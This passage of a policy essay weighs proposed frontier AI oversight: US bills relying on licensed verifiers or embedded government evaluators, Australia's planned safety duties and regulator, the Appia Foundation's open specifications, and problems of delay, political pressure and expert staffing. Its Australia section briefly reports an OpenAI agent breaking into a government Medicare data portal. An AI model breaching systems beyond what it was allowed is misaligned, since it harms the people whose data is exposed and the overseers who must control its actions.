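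Two bills from late 2026 come closer to Amodei's idea than the FRONTIER Act does. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it relies on licensed verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff or customers used them. That would largely avoid the problem of developers paying their own testers, but the government would need to find the evaluators.

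### Australia's plan

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data, but the government did not learn of the breach until September. On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate mandatory safety and security rules for every frontier AI company operating in the country.

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish a safety framework, and keep up with changes in the rules. An Office of AI in the prime minister's department is designing the standards. As of July, the government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027, and parliament would vote on it. A new regulator would enforce the rules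 with "significant penalties".

Australia's AI Safety Institute, which sits in the industry department, would do the testing instead of the regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Keeping the two apart is sensible, because a tester that does not have to defend a penalty can more easily admit that a test was flawed. The separation would be more convincing if the institute sat outside a department whose job is to help industry.

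The Office of AI has a mixed purpose too. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page lists its tasks as including legislating the AI standard and helping to "unlock AI training in Australia". The same standards will set energy and water rules for data centres and protect copyright. A developer could therefore offer to build a large data centre while asking the same officials for easier safety tests.

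Australia has not decided how to treat companies that report their own mistakes. A parliamentary committee recommended limiting how such reports can be used against the companies, to encourage them to come forward early. The government's announcement did not mention this, though it accepted a separate recommendation to explore the idea. The government had good reason to be unforgiving after waiting three months to hear about Medicare, but it could still punish companies that report late while protecting those that report promptly.

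The government also has to define what counts as a frontier AI company, a serious risk and an acceptable independent evaluation before anyone can say how strict the plan is.

### Appia and open specifications

The Appia Foundation is a private alternative in which organisations develop open specifications that anyone can read and use. The Linux Foundation, which houses many shared software projects, hosts it. This approach could be quicker than the formal European route, and start-ups can follow the specifications without paying for them.

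But openness does not determine who votes. Like the Frontier Model Forum, the Linux Foundation is classed as a business league for American tax purposes, and companies provide much of its money. Its larger projects often give their biggest funders seats on a governing board and leave technical decisions to a separate committee. If Appia works this way, outsiders could see a weak clause but might not be able to change it. Publishing a specification also doesn't give anyone the power to enforce it, so customers or governments would have to insist on it.

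### Delay, politics and staff

Amodei worries that AI could change beyond recognition in the several years Congress can take to act. The bills would add further delay after they passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the main rules. If it passed in March 2027, those rules would be due around September, and licensing could begin only after that.

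A legislature can reduce the delay by fixing the duties in law and letting an agency update the tests. The EU did roughly this, and its experts finished the code in about ten months, faster than the formal standards committees. The private Standards Authority has not published anything yet.

Political pressure is harder to deal with because it can look like ordinary democratic control. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). An elected government is entitled to oppose a bill, but it is more troubling when officials can quietly change a test result, because voters never find out.

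To guard against misuse of suspension orders, the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to give written reasons before making a suspension final, and to justify an order at a hearing if the developer challenged it. The developer could then go to court. The Act would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, which might prevent another improvised freeze like the one Anthropic suffered in June. Trahan has called the current federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

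These safeguards protect developers from an overzealous Secretary but do much less about one who is too timid to act. The summary describes no way for a verifier or the public to appeal if the Secretary does nothing about the verifier's warning of a catastrophe. Publishing each warning after a short delay, with any dangerous details removed, would at least make it embarrassing for the Secretary not to act.

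The shortage of staff may be the most serious problem, because an agency that cannot understand a model has to trust somebody who can. After Australia's announcement, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The same concern applies to the American centre, which currently has neither a permanent director nor much money to hire experts. Licensed verifiers are a partial solution, since private firms can pay more than a government agency, but the agency still needs enough experts to notice when a verifier has done a poor job.
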